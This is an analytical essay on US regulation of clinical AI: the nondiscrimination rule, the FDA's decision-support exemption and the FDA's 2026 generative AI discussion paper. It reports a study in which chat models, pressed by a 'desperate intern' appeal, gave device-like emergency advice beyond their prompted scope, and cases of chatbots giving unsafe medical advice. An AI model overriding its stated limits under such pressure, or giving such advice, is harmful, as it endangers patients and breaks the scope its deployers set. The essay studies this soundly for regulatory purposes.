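Other rules also leave gaps, because many of the decision support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for those tools. The essay advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power to insist on this, though a large hospital group may have it.

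### The duty that hospitals still have

The nondiscrimination rule (45 CFR 92.210) implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. HTI-5 does not repeal it, and ONC relied on it when defending the removal of the disclosures. The nondiscrimination rule binds organisations that provide or insure health care with federal money, which includes almost every US hospital. These organisations are the deployers, and ONC's rule placed no duties on them.

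A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools for supporting patient care decisions use variables or factors that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each such tool, it must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, a requirement that has applied since May 2025. Both duties apply whether the hospital bought the tool from its records vendor, bought it elsewhere or built it. The rule does not require a hospital to publish its findings or tell patients about the tool.

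The source attributes would have helped hospitals with the first step, because vendors had to state whether a tool used variables such as race, sex and date of birth. ONC said in its 2024 leaflet that the disclosures could give clinicians information to help them comply with the nondiscrimination requirements. The California Department of Justice therefore objected that the repeal would make compliance much harder. Hospitals still have to comply, but vendors no longer have to give them information they need to do so.

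Even the first step is difficult with a general-purpose model. The hospital group's referral tool reads letters rather than a list of input variables, and a family doctor's letter almost always gives the patient's age and sex and may mention ethnicity or a disability. It is sensible to assume that the nondiscrimination rule applies, because a model can respond to these details even if nobody designed it to. California's letter describes a study led by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, in which researchers gave language models psychiatric cases with and without the patient's race. Two models recommended medication for a case of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder only when the case did not state the patient's race.

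The hospital group could run a similar test on its own tool by changing only the patient's stated ethnicity or sex in a set of referral letters and checking whether the proposed urgency level changes. A clinician would have to review any differences, because sex affects the likelihood of many diseases and a change would be medically justified for some conditions. The group could run the test without any information from the model developer, and repeat it whenever the developer updated the model or the IT staff rewrote the prompt.

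A tool could pass the test and still be unsafe. If it underrated the urgency of one in ten urgent letters, at the same rate for every group of patients, it would raise no concern about discrimination. The nondiscrimination rule would not require the hospital to find that error, and from 28 December no ONC rule will require a records vendor that sells such a tool to look for it.

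## The FDA's exemption for advice a clinician can check

When ONC repealed its disclosures, it argued that algorithm safety was partly a matter for the FDA. However, the FDA can regulate software only if it is a medical device. Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Taken literally, this would cover almost any software that advises a doctor about a patient. Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section excludes five kinds of software, including electronic patient records, administrative software for hospitals and, in paragraph (1)(E), clinical decision support that meets four criteria.

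General chatbots such as ChatGPT stay outside device law without using this exemption. Their makers state that the products are not meant for diagnosis or treatment, so the products do not fit the definition of a device. A company that wants doctors to use its software for medical decisions has to meet the four criteria or follow the FDA's rules for devices.

### The four criteria

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. This guidance is not legally binding, but it tells makers which products the agency intends to regulate. The table simplifies the criteria and takes its examples from the guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so each example in the middle column must also meet the other three.

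| Criterion | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical equipment | Reads a radiologist's report of low bone density and lists follow-up options | Analyses an ECG waveform to detect an irregular heartbeat |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Matches a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines | Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings, using information that nobody can trace to accepted sources |
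| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Gives a doctor a list of approved asthma treatments | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes |
| 4. Enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's data match a named guideline | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing which details it relied on |

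The first two criteria concern the software's input data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. A referral tool that read only the text of letters would meet the first criterion. If its vendor also let it interpret photographs of rashes that family doctors attached, it would be analysing medical images and lose the exemption, even with the same underlying model.

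The radiology example in the second row fails because of its sources, as Faruq and Deoras explained in their FDA town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The FDA expects software to use "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A language model could have trouble meeting this expectation because it learns from a huge mixture of text and usually cannot trace an answer to particular documents.

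Under the third criterion, the software must advise a professional, so software that advises patients never qualifies. It can offer options, ranked or unranked, but it must not replace or direct the professional's judgement. The FDA considers an alarm for sepsis or stroke a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. That description seems to fit Epic's sepsis score when a hospital uses it to trigger alerts.

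### What the clinician must be able to check

The fourth criterion is the one that involves transparency. The maker must intend the software to let a professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose:

- the intended use, including which professionals should use the software and for which patients
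- the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have
- the general method behind the recommendations, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or "AI/ML techniques"
- the data behind that method, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients and whether the developer tested the software on separate data
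- the results of clinical validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely
- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The FDA wants makers to describe the underlying sources in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also asks them to start with the information that matters most for the decision and avoid overloading the reader. Makers may take another approach if it still allows independent review.

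The mammogram example in the table shows how much the FDA expects. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling described its purpose, users and patients. The FDA still considers it a device because a doctor could not tell which information the software had taken from the patient's record or which variables most influenced the advice. The labelling also left out how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, so the doctor could not judge whether the results would apply elsewhere.

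Much of this resembles ONC's source attributes. The main difference is that ONC's list described a tool in general, while the FDA also expects the software to explain its advice about each patient. A nurse who read the source attributes of a sepsis score could have learned how accurate it was, but not why it had flagged a particular patient.

### Disclosure as the price of an exemption

Unlike ONC's rule, the Cures Act doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. The maker of the mammogram software can keep the software's details private as long as it follows the rules for devices, which can include FDA review before sale. To avoid those rules, it has to make the software's advice something a clinician can check.

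Some products also cannot qualify for the exemption, however much their developers disclose. For example, software that analyzes medical scans or warns of sepsis is still a device.

The exemption gives makers a commercial reason to be transparent, since FDA review costs time and money. But the check on them is fairly weak. Makers decide for themselves whether they meet the criteria, although they can ask the FDA for a determination. The guidance mentions that usability testing may be needed in some cases to check whether clinicians can actually review the basis for the advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of the March town hall, records that the agency had no specific recommendations for such tests but might ask to see the results if it doubted that a product qualified.

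Makers provide these disclosures to stay exempt, and the exemption gives hospitals no right to demand them. It also doesn't require anyone to monitor how the software performs after the sale, because the device reporting rules don't apply to software that isn't a device.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on the four criteria in September 2022. It published a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington considered the change more modest, writing in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the new version keeps many of the existing policies.

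The biggest change concerns software that makes a single recommendation. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". In practice, a developer seemingly had to offer a list even when only one treatment made sense. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute.

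The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, and software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgical specialist. Software that produces a single risk score can also qualify.

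This concession is less secure than a statutory exemption. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) points out that enforcement discretion is policy, not law, so a later administration could withdraw it. The FDA also has not explained how a developer should decide when only one option is appropriate.

That gap matters for a tool like the hospital group's, which proposes a single urgency level for each letter. The rheumatologists in Roberts's study often disagreed about urgency, so a records vendor selling such a tool would find it hard to argue, by comparison with the back pain example, that each letter has only one appropriate level. The vendor could show two ranked levels instead. That would fit the third criterion better, though a busy clinician might just take the first.

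The FDA also changed its reasoning on urgent decisions, with little practical effect. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. It now holds that such software fails the fourth, because the clinician has no time to review the basis for the advice. The text of 6 January still contained some of the old wording, as National Law Review noted, and the FDA removed it in the corrected version. The change does mean that urgent software cannot benefit from the concession for single recommendations, which applies only to products that meet the fourth criterion.

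The boundary of "time-critical" remains vague. The FDA may exercise enforcement discretion for software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but not for software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. At the town hall, Deoras added that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours would be disqualified. A vendor would therefore have trouble classifying a referral tool whose top urgency level is "see within a day".

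The FDA's position on urgency is based on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A clinician may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the software did not mention it. The FDA reasons that the bias gets worse under time pressure. It also considers how automated the software is, but sets no threshold. A specialist who reviews dozens of referral proposals in a row may have enough time for each and still fall into the habit of accepting them. The fourth criterion would not necessarily catch this, because it concerns what the maker enables the clinician to do.

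### Whether a language model can show its basis

The FDA announced the revision as being about AI, but the guidance hardly discusses AI, and Covington describes it as silent on the subject. The guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as an example of a method that a maker might disclose, and its mammogram example involves an algorithm trained on past cases. It does not discuss language models, medical chatbots or AI-written referral letters.

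When asked about language models at the town hall, Deoras said that software using one may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. This confirms that the FDA does not exclude language models as such, but Deoras did not explain what would be sufficient.

One candidate is a cited source. If a tool retrieves a passage from a current guideline, shows it to the doctor and explains how it applies to the patient, the doctor can read the passage and decide whether the recommendation follows, much as with the kidney failure software in the table. A bare reference would probably not be enough. The FDA considers one tool for choosing depression treatments a device, partly because users could not open the full reports of the studies behind it and partly because the tool did not identify the studies that best matched the patient.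 A language model can also cite a study that does not exist or does not support its advice, so the software would need to link to the real document.

A written rationale is harder to judge because a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, so a convincing explanation may not describe what determined the answer. This is a problem if "basis" means the factors that caused the output, since the doctor has only the model's explanation to go on. It isn't if "basis" means the reasons that justify a recommendation, which a doctor can check against the patient's record and the guideline without knowing how the model works. The FDA's examples support both readings, because the agency asks for guidelines and studies but also for the variables that influenced the advice.

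The first reading is more workable, and for a narrow tool it may give a clinician most of what she needs. For example, the referral tool might propose an early appointment because a letter mentions six weeks of swollen joints and the local criteria list this as a sign of inflammatory arthritis. A specialist can check both facts in a minute. But if the letter also mentions sudden loss of vision and the model overlooks it, the rationale will still look complete. The specialist would find the omission only by reading the whole letter, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

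Even a good rationale covers only part of the FDA's list. The vendor would also have to describe the data behind the tool, but the developer of a general-purpose model might not disclose its training data. The vendor could partly make up for this by testing the finished tool on real referral letters and publishing the results for different groups of patients. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept these results in place of a description of the training data.

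### Telling a model to stay within the exemption

A clinician can also ask a general-purpose model for advice that its maker never meant it to give. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could stop models from giving such advice. They used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. The prompt described each model as a decision support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation, that should support a professional's judgement and avoid specific directives, especially in emergencies. In a second version of the test, they added 48 examples of device and non-device software copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

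In each of five specialties, the researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, asked for help with an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally appealed for help as a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They repeated each set of three requests five times, so each percentage below is out of 25 responses. A response counted as device-like if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment for the emergency.

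| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

With the short prompt, Llama-3 also began to give device-like advice in four preventive-care answers, then replaced the text with a refusal. The added examples did not help with emergencies, and with the intern's appeal they coincided with far more device-like answers from Llama-3. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in every emergency even before the intern's appeal.

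Weissman and colleagues concluded that prompts based on the FDA's guidance were not enough to keep a model within the exemption. The first version of their study, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), used only the short prompt and already showed this, with the same percentages for that prompt. The second version shows that longer instructions did not fix the problem.

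The results apply to two models, both now old, in ordinary chat sessions. The researchers did not test other ways of prompting, or software that blocks certain answers before a user sees them. A vendor would have to repeat the test on its own product.

The study also measured the legal category of the advice, not its safety. A model that refused to mention naloxone, the antidote for an opioid overdose, would have followed its instructions and left the patient worse off. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their table of responses, where Llama-3 suggests aspirin for an opioid overdose.

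They suggested that developers could find better ways to restrict a model's output to an approved use, or that the FDA could create a form of authorisation for general decision support that is not tied to one condition. They acknowledged that nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety and effectiveness of a system with such a broad purpose.

### Intended use and disclaimers

The legal definition of a device depends on what the maker intends, so device-like output alone does not make a chatbot a device. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets consumers upload their health records. The company promotes it for understanding test results and preparing for appointments, but states that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If the FDA disagreed, the product could not meet all four criteria for the exemption, because it advises patients and not professionals.

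The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the FDA should disagree. The agency can look beyond a maker's statements for evidence of intended use, including how the product is designed, how the maker distributes it and what the maker knows about how customers use it. According to the essay, OpenAI knows people ask its chatbots about their health, so its failure to prevent them from seeking a diagnosis is a deliberate design feature.

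The argument is fairly strong for a product with "Health" in its name that reads medical records. It is weaker for a general chatbot, because people also look up their symptoms in search engines and textbooks, and a publisher that knows this does not obviously become a device maker. The FDA may use such evidence, but the essay does not show that it is required to.

Disclaimers are also common on products with a much clearer medical purpose. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, listed 16 health applications that used language models and were on or close to the market in late 2024. They found none approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States. One of the 16, a blood pressure app with an estimated five million downloads, offered a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor". New users saw a notice that the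 app was no substitute for professional advice.

The researchers told the chatbot about chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, which can be signs of a blood clot in the lungs. It suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. Freyer and colleagues considered the app a medical device despite its notice, because it claimed a medical purpose. They thought the problem was a lack of enforcement by regulators and the app stores that distributed it.

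Those who favour lighter regulation argue that device rules are a poor fit for fast-changing software, raise costs and drive development abroad. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported risk-based rules but insisted that "device" should not include software outside the statutory definition. Judging a product by its intended use does give developers some certainty. Otherwise, the maker of a general-purpose model might have to prove it safe for every medical question anyone could type.

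That certainty disadvantages the people who use the model anyway. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that health care providers increasingly use language models for clinical decisions, although the models are not intended for that purpose. A doctor in the hospital group might ask the general model which antibiotic to prescribe. A vendor selling a tool for that question would have to explain the tool's data, methods and validation to stay exempt, but a developer that disclaims medical use can supply a model that gives the same advice and disclose none of this.

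## The FDA's rules for AI-enabled devices and its 2026 paper on generative AI

A software maker that cannot use the exemption for decision support must follow the rules for medical devices. It must name an intended use, submit evidence for that use to the FDA unless the device is a low-risk type, and report certain failures after the sale. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, most of which do not use generative AI.

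### Evidence before the sale and reports after it

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The American Hospital Association puts the share of AI devices using this process at more than 96%, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process. High-risk devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

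The evidence a maker gives the FDA always concerns the device's stated use. The maker of a sepsis alert, for example, would say which patients the software monitors and what staff should do after an alert, then show how well it performs for those patients. The label must give the intended use, with instructions and warnings. If the maker tested the alert only on adults, the FDA's review would give a hospital no evidence that it worked in a children's ward.

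After the sale, the maker must investigate complaints, control design changes and file reports under the device reporting rules. Reporting works badly for errors that nobody recognises. If a referral tool proposes a six-month wait and the patient gets worse, the family doctor may never learn that software was involved. The FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices, but makers have no general duty to keep measuring an AI device's accuracy at each hospital.

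In January 2025 the FDA published non-binding draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit for review. The draft covers the whole life of a product. It recommends that makers describe the device, its user interface and its label, and explain how they assessed its risks. They should also describe the data they used, how they developed and validated the model, how they will monitor its performance and how they protect it from attack. Mondaq reproduces the draft's table of recommended documents. The draft also includes an example model card and shows how it could fit into the public summary of a 510(k) submission.

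Two industry associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, asked for changes to the draft. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, they complained that it was written with complex AI in mind and applied the same approach to simpler systems.

### How much the public can read

The FDA publishes a summary of each device it authorises. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries for 24% of the devices stated that no clinical performance study had been done, while just over half reported one. Only about 2% of the reported studies were randomised, and fewer than a third gave results by sex.

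A device may be safe even if it has not been tested in a clinical study. For example, a developer can show that software for measuring organ volume on scans matches an older product by running it on stored images. The FDA's reviewers also see much more than they publish. But a hospital choosing between two products usually has only the summary, the label and whatever the vendor agrees to share. The hospital may know that the FDA found a product equivalent to an older one, but not how well it works for a particular group of patients, such as women over 70.

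### A change plan for a sepsis alert

A device maker normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Each retraining of a model could count as such a change. A predetermined change control plan avoids repeated submissions by letting the FDA authorise a set of future changes in advance. The agency accepted the first plans as early as 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorised it to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

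A plan has three parts. The table applies them to an imaginary sepsis alert, and the figures are invented.

| Part | What the maker sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and what will stay the same | Retrain the model once a year on recent adult inpatients. The inputs, the 0 to 100 score and the intended use do not change. |
| Modification protocol | The data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users | Test on 20,000 hospital stays from sites that supplied no training data. The new version must catch at least as large a share of sepsis cases as the old one, among men and among women, with at most 5% more alerts. |
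| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Benefit: the model keeps up with changes in patients and treatment. Risk: past alerts have altered the records from which the new version learns. |

The risk in the last row is easy to overlook. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis. The record then shows a patient with worrying signs and no sepsis, and a model retrained on many such records may learn that the signs are harmless. The protocol could require clinicians to review a sample of these records and correct the labels before retraining.

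If next year's version catches 64% of cases, up from 60%, issues 3% more alerts, and improves for both sexes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. The maker would still have to document the tests and tell hospitals what had changed. A version that caught more cases overall but fewer among women would fail, and the maker would have to keep the old version or send the new one for review. The plan covers only adults, so extending the alert to children would need a new submission however well it performed.

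### When the model developer makes the change

In that example, the maker chooses the training data and the release date. Suppose instead that the hospital group's records vendor sells a referral tool that also interprets photographs of rashes, which makes it a device. The tool sends each letter and photograph to a general-purpose model through an API. The vendor is the device maker, but the model developer decides what goes into a new version and when to release it.

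Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the difficulty as a tension between plans that list changes in advance and systems whose changes are hard to specify in advance. The vendor could write "move to the developer's next version" in the first part of its plan and put all the detail into the tests. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept such an open-ended description, since the agency would be approving a change that neither it nor the vendor could describe.

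The tests would therefore have to be demanding. The vendor might keep 1,000 past referrals whose urgency levels specialists have agreed on, 200 of them urgent, and run every new version on them several times because the output can vary. Even if a version rated none of the 200 urgent letters too low, its true error rate on such letters could be as high as 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. A hospital that receives 2,000 urgent letters a year might then place 30 patients too far down the list.

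A plan also assumes that the tests come before the release, so the vendor needs a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version of the model until it has tested the next one. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, advises device makers to negotiate this now, along with advance notice of changes. Innolitics has also proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch changes that a cloud company makes without notice. That would limit the damage, though patients could be exposed to an untested version for up to a day.

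Even a fixed version usually has an end date. When the developer retires it, the vendor must have a replacement that passes or take the tool off the market. If the vendor withdraws the tool, hospitals that had reorganised their referral work around it would have to go back to reading every letter in full.

### The paper of August 2026

The FDA took up these questions in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. The 30-page paper contains 26 questions for the public, who could respond under docket FDA-2026-N-7874 until 19 October. The agency stressed that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and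 the main guidance documents followed several years later.

The FDA starts from the premise that ordinary software testing may not work for generative AI. Makers usually test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but with generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to the paper as quoted by RAPS.

The agency suggests judging the risk of each function on two scales. One is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions:

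- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future heart attack or stroke
- information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action, such as prescribing a drug without a doctor.

The other scale measures how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. By the same logic, software that only gives advice can carry more risk than software that acts. Innolitics notes that the FDA places advice on adjusting a patient's insulin high on the chart.

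The FDA would judge an output by what it does, not how the maker words it, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive. If a chat begins with general information and ends by telling the patient what to take, the agency would judge it by where such conversations realistically go. The FDA is also considering whether the same answer is riskier when it goes to a patient or a generalist, who may be less able than a specialist to spot a mistake. For tools that decide who needs urgent care, it counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors, since sending everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

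The referral tool would probably fall under information that directs an action, with serious consequences if it rates an urgent letter too low. If the vendor let it book appointments by itself, it would move further along the first scale, even with the same model. The chart's implications for the vendor are less certain. Covington points out that the FDA did not say which functions are devices at all, how the chart relates to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each region would require.

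### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

Medicine tests a doctor's knowledge, watches her work under supervision and reviews her later, without examining her on every patient she might meet. The FDA asks whether it could evaluate generative AI in a similar way. The first stage would be benchmarking, a large set of tests that involve no patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, which the FDA puts into four groups. The examples in the table are illustrations for the referral tool.

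| Group | What the tests would cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope, even under manipulation; admitting uncertainty | The last line of a long letter mentions sudden loss of vision. Does the tool propose the highest urgency? |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations; clear communication | Does the tool apply the hospital's criteria for inflammatory arthritis correctly? |
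| Generalisability | Stable results when the wording or order changes; performance for different groups of patients | Does the level change if the family doctor lists the same symptoms in another order? |
| Agentic conduct, for software that carries out tasks in several steps | Safe planning; noticing failed steps; asking a person before acting irreversibly | If the tool can cancel appointments, does it wait for approval? |

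Refusing too often would count as a failure too, which it did not in the study by Weissman and colleagues.

The device maker would set the pass marks beforehand, and the people judging the answers would be independent of both the maker and the model developer. The FDA appears willing to let another language model do the judging if it meets the same standard of independence. It also recognises that public benchmarks can be misleading, because a model may have seen the questions during training.

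The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check the device in real or realistic use. A maker might run it on past patients' records, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its output on real cases. The maker could also use "shadow deployment", running the software on live cases without showing staff its answers. A prospective study, possibly a randomised trial, would be the most demanding option, and the FDA says not every device would need one.

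Shadow deployment would suit the referral tool. For a few months specialists would triage letters as usual while the software recorded its own proposals, and the vendor would compare the two without any risk to patients. The vendor would still have to decide what counts as the right answer. The FDA mentions the consensus of a panel or the performance of a median clinician, and these could give quite different results when doctors disagree as often as the rheumatologists in Roberts's study. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the paper also suggests comparing the device with the care patients would get without it, such as a long wait for a specialist. A tool could perform worse than a good specialist and still be better than that wait.

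Shadow deployment would not show how the tool changes the specialists' decisions, because they never see its proposals. The FDA acknowledges that some devices may need to be tested together with the clinicians who use them.

All this testing would apply to the finished product as the maker configures it, including its prompt, sources and interface, so a model developer's own medical benchmark scores would count for little. The approach is narrower than the general authorisation that Weissman and colleagues suggested, because the tests would follow from each device's intended use. Unlike a doctor's licence, which covers whatever patients bring her, the FDA's version would still cover only the uses on the maker's label.

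### Less proof before the sale, more monitoring after it

The most contested idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The agency describes three monitoring methods: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after every change to the model, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. It also asks whether other AI systems could do part of this work, and how to evaluate them.

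Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. A premarket study tests one version of the software on one group of patients, often months before launch, and a small company has to pay for it before it earns anything. Monitoring can reveal failures that no one thought to test for. The consultancy sells this kind of monitoring work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that a trial of last year's model provides little evidence about a device that runs on this year's.

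The argument against this approach is that patients bear the risk while the evidence is collected. The size of that risk depends on how quickly monitoring finds errors. Suppose the referral tool rates one letter in 100 dangerously low and clinicians review a random sample of 100 letters a month. More than a third of the monthly samples would contain no such error. Reviewers would catch more of these errors if they concentrated on the letters the tool rated least urgent.

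*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) doubts that the FDA will follow through. The agency's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows data collected after a device goes on sale to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use such data. She also thinks that the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, whereas the proposals for testing devices before they go on sale seem to fit existing processes.

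The FDA is considering options for handling device changes that range from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The original benchmark results could serve as the baseline, with the maker rerunning the same tests after every update. The agency also asks how makers should detect changes made by a model developer, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

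### Confidential files on general-purpose models

A device maker may not be able to tell the FDA much about a model it rents. Before the agency's first advisory meeting on generative AI in 2024, FDA staff wrote that makers may not know all the data behind such a model. The 2026 paper suggests using an existing programme that lets a company deposit confidential information in a "master file", which the FDA consults when another company's product depends on it. MedTech Dive compares this to a capsule manufacturer filing its details once for all the drug companies that buy from it.

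A model developer could use such a file to describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of patients, and to commit to giving notice of updates. The vendor of the referral tool would then cite the file with the developer's permission, without reading it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

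This gets information from the company that has it to a reader with the expertise to use it, which ONC's disclosures often failed to do. But the hospital would not see any of it, and the file would not help with tools outside the FDA's authority, including those that qualify for the decision support exemption.

Model developers would also need a reason to take part. The FDA mentions their "limited incentive to disclose", as Innolitics quotes it, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices are a small market for a company whose model serves hundreds of other industries. A developer that wanted device makers as customers might still see an advantage, since its model would be easier to get through review than a competitor's. The commitment on updates may matter more to a device maker than the rest of the file, because it directly affects whether the device can stay on the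 market.

### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales but wanted objective criteria and worked examples, because without them two companies could place similar products differently. It also worried that sharp boundaries on the chart would impose much heavier requirements for small differences in how products work, so companies would design around the boundaries and pay less attention to the actual risk. The Chamber opposed treating tools for patients as riskier by default, arguing that a tool that gathers points to discuss at a future appointment is very different from one that tells a patient to change a dose today.

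The Chamber also disliked the comparison with doctors. It thought "competency" implied a general, human-like ability, and asked for tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use. The two sides may differ little in practice, because the FDA also proposes to test the finished device for its intended use. The word could still matter, because hospital staff might assume that a device that had passed a "competency" assessment was good at medicine in general.

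Provider groups were more concerned with responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This argument is persuasive for a finished product, but less so when a hospital writes its own prompt, as the hospital group did, because neither the model developer nor any vendor has tested the model with that prompt. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, has also called for oversight proportionate to risk.

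Similar groups disagreed about monitoring when the FDA asked for their views in 2025. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after the sale and that medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it. Device companies preferred to keep the existing rules and opposed a monitoring duty for every product. The FDA's exchange of lighter evidence requirements before the sale for more monitoring afterward would therefore be hard to agree on, because companies would have to accept the kind of duty they had resisted.

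### Prof. Valmed and the finished model

In 2025, Prof. Valmed, a German company's software built on a general-purpose model, received the CE mark required to sell a medical device in the EU. It answers health professionals' clinical questions using a GPT-4-class model that draws on a collection of vetted medical sources. Freyer and colleagues had found no approved device of this kind in late 2024.

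Prof. Valmed is in Class IIb, the second highest of the EU's four risk classes, so an independent certification body had to assess it. The certificate covers the product for its stated purpose and users, but not the underlying model, so it gives no assurance to a doctor who uses that model through an ordinary chatbot. Doctors also learn little about the evidence, because EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices. The maker of a Class IIb device must update a safety report at least once a year but does not have to publish it.

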